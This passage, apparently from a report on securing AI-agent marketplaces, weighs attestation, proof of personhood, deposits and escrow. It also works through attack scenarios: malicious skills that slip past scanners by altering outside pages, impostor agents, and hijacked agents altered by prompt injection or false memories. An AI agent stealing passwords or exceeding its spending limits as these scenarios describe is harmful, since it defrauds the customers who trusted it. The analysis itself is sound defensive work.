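| Someone combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

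The 84% depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and would be lower if they had included more prompt injections. A panel of five models judged the outcomes, and four of them were also being tested. The checks that compare keys, models and instructions require little judgement, so their results are more reliable than the overall 84%.

The software that Nguyen and Husain released lets an organisation check a caller's signed report. This is the feature most useful to a marketplace, but it has no measured results. The results above come from a simulation that ran in one process, where each organisation checked its own agent's setup.

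The report also comes from the machine that hosts the agent, which a hostile seller controls. The seller would not even need to falsify the report, because it could certify an agent whose approved instructions are to steal. A hash would show that those instructions had not changed, but would not reveal what they were. ATI therefore suits organisations that already have some reason to trust each other, and a marketplace still has to decide whose certificates to accept. Nguyen and Husain add that ATI does not detect stolen keys, and that its certificates and logs may expose who does business with whom.

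### Proof of personhood

A marketplace could limit how many identities each person has without learning anyone's name. Proof of personhood shows that a credential belongs to a human who does not already hold one. All of that person's agents would then trace back to the same credential.

Puzzles meant to tell people from machines no longer work. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* cites researchers whose models solved Google's reCAPTCHA every time. Reid and colleagues say that checks based on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards are hard to scale.

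Such checks would exclude honest people who lack the required document, phone or card. They also reduce anonymity, because whoever inspects a document may be able to link the credential to a name. Friedman and Resnick's blind signatures would break that link. But hiding principals completely can stop platforms from banning them, as in the Chinese system that He and colleagues built.

One compromise is a pseudonym that stays the same within one marketplace but differs in others. The marketplace could ban the person behind it without knowing their name. Victims would still have nobody to sue, unless the pseudonym's issuer could reveal the name under a court order.

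People can also rent out their credentials. With a limit of three skills per person, an attacker would need 395 people to match the ClawHub campaign. Renting their credentials at an assumed $20 each would cost $7,900. That might discourage a mass campaign, but an attacker who needs only one convincing identity would spend just $20.

### Putting money at risk

Staking money lets an honest newcomer get a higher limit immediately, without a long record or a public identity. The marketplace can also use a forfeited deposit to compensate victims. Hu and Rong recommend small deposits for low-impact work, and larger ones as an agent's privileges and the harm it could do increase.

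Even when sellers put down deposits, the marketplace must still detect and prove misconduct. Large deposits also favour rich sellers and do not deter an attacker who is willing to lose the money to cause damage. A marketplace can compare a deposit with the value of open orders, but it cannot easily put a price on a customer's passwords or order history.

Escrow avoids some of these problems, but an attacker can target the evaluator who releases the payment. *SoK* describes four such attacks: bribing an evaluator, filling the selection pool with fake evaluators, running both the seller and the evaluator, and manipulating the assignment so that a hostile evaluator gets the job. It suggests choosing evaluators at random, requiring deposits from them and looking for unusual patterns of approval. An evaluator's deposit has to cover many jobs. If an evaluator could approve ten fraudulent $100 jobs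 before anyone noticed, its approvals would be worth up to $1,000 to the seller, and a $100 deposit would do little to prevent a bribe.

### One procedure for skills and hired agents

The table combines these defences. The numbers are illustrative, and none of the studies described here tests the whole procedure.

| Step | Skill | Hired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Scan the files and review flagged skills; identify the principal or take a deposit | Run test jobs and record the declared model, tools and instructions; identify the principal or take a deposit |
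| Starting level | Three listings per principal, no place on the trending list, and a pause at 100 installs until someone reviews the skill | $1 an order and public data only |
| Monitoring | Rescan files and linked pages | Track total exposure, complaints and changes from a fixed baseline |
| Promotion | Lift the install limit after review and clean use | Require clean orders from independent customers, and a larger stake |
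| Re-examination after an update | Keep offering the old version until the new one passes | Drop one level until the agent completes a shorter clean run |
| Demotion | Stop new installs | Freeze spending and access; ban the principal for theft |
| Appeal | Restore the listing if the evidence fails | Restore the level and return any frozen stake |
| Removal | Disable installed copies | Cancel logins and payment permissions |

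At low levels, a seller can remain pseudonymous. Hu and Rong would require a legal identity or a qualified pseudonym for high-stakes work. The marketplace should count only independent customers it already has some reason to trust, as flow-based systems do. A fingerprint match should lead to a review, never an automatic ban.

The marketplace should re-examine an agent after every major update. Hu and Rong also treat the time after such an update as a period of probation. For a hired agent, a signed report such as ATI's could reveal updates that the seller does not announce. An agent should lose less standing when its seller announces an update than when its seller hides one, or sellers will have no reason to announce updates.

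A marketplace needs staff to handle appeals. On a registry of 65,000 mostly harmless skills, the best detector that Yang and colleagues tested would wrongly flag about 4,100. If each review took 15 minutes, clearing them would take one full-time reviewer about six months. Flagged skills should therefore start with tight limits instead of a ban, and reviewers should begin with the skills that the most users are waiting for.

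Hu and Rong recommend transparent decisions that sellers can appeal, with penalties only for faults that others can verify. When a marketplace suspends an agent over a complaint, it should freeze the stake until the appeal ends.

When a marketplace removes a skill, it must also stop the skill on machines that already have it. The registry can publish a signed list of withdrawn versions, and each customer's harness can check the list and refuse to load them. If the harness checks once a day, a withdrawn skill may keep running for up to 24 hours. A machine that can't reach the registry would not receive the list. Approvals that expire daily would stop the skill on those machines, but a long registry outage would then disable every legitimate skill as well. The marketplace must also tell users to change any passwords the skill could read, since removing it does not recover stolen data.

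### A mass publisher

Suppose an attacker recruits 12 people who pass the identity check. With three listings each, they can publish 36 skills. A scanner that catches 93% of malicious skills would miss two or three on average, but it might miss all 36 if they were near-copies of one another. In that case, the pause at 100 installs per skill limits the campaign to 3,600 installs before a person reviews the skills.

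The limit per principal provides most of the protection. If the marketplace applied the limit to each account instead, the attacker could open enough accounts to match ClawHub's 1,184 malicious packages, and the pause would still allow 118,400 installs.

Even the smaller campaign could steal passwords from up to 3,600 machines. A skill that relies on an outside page, as AIR's did, could also pass human review and then turn hostile between scans of the page.

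### A patient impostor

This attacker rents someone's identity, completes 3,000 honest orders and reaches level 4. The attacker does nothing that scans or monitoring could detect before the theft, so only the limits and the stake offer protection.

Level 4 allows $10,000 in open orders. If the attacker can keep 80% of what it takes, it gains $8,000 and still makes a $3,000 profit after forfeiting a $5,000 stake. The marketplace could lower the limit to $6,250, so that the attacker would gain only the $5,000 it forfeits. The stake would then be 80% of the exposure and, on the figures used earlier, would cost an honest seller nearly two-thirds of its fee. Escrow could be cheaper, because a fake supplier would receive nothing until the customer confirmed delivery.

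Without escrow, customers could still lose $1,250 more than the stake covers. The attacker may also want the order histories and logins that come with level 4, and accept losing $5,000 to get them. If customers approved each payment separately, they would not need to hand over their logins, but the agent would still need to see past orders to compare them.

### A hijacked veteran

Here an attacker takes over an honest agent that has reached level 4. The agent's identity, record and stake are all genuine, but the stake belongs to the victim, so the attacker loses nothing if the marketplace seizes it.

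The best defence depends on how the attacker got in. If the attacker edited the agent's instructions and the host is still honest, a check like ATI's should detect the change. It would miss a false memory or a prompt injection, because these leave the approved setup unchanged. If the attacker controls the host, they can falsify the report the check relies on.

Hard spending limits work in all these cases if payments pass through the marketplace. Suppose the agent normally spends $500 a day and the marketplace pauses it at $2,000 a day. A hijacker who spends quickly gets $2,000 instead of $10,000. One who stays just below $2,000 a day avoids the pause, but if orders stay open for a week so that customers can complain, the hijacker reaches the $10,000 limit on open orders after about five days. The change test may raise an alarm sooner if the orders look unusual.

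An attacker who hijacks a skill publisher faces a different barrier. The marketplace holds the altered version of the skill for examination, and existing users keep the old one. The attack gets through if the scanner misses the change or if the attacker alters only an outside page.

Once the developer has replaced the keys and restored the approved setup, the hijacked agent can return one level lower with its record intact. It is harder to decide on appeal whether the developer should also lose the stake. Hu and Rong warn that penalising accidents may drive honest sellers away, while penalising only malice gives careless sellers no reason to improve. If the developer had ignored a known security fault, a marketplace could take enough of the stake to compensate customers and return the rest.
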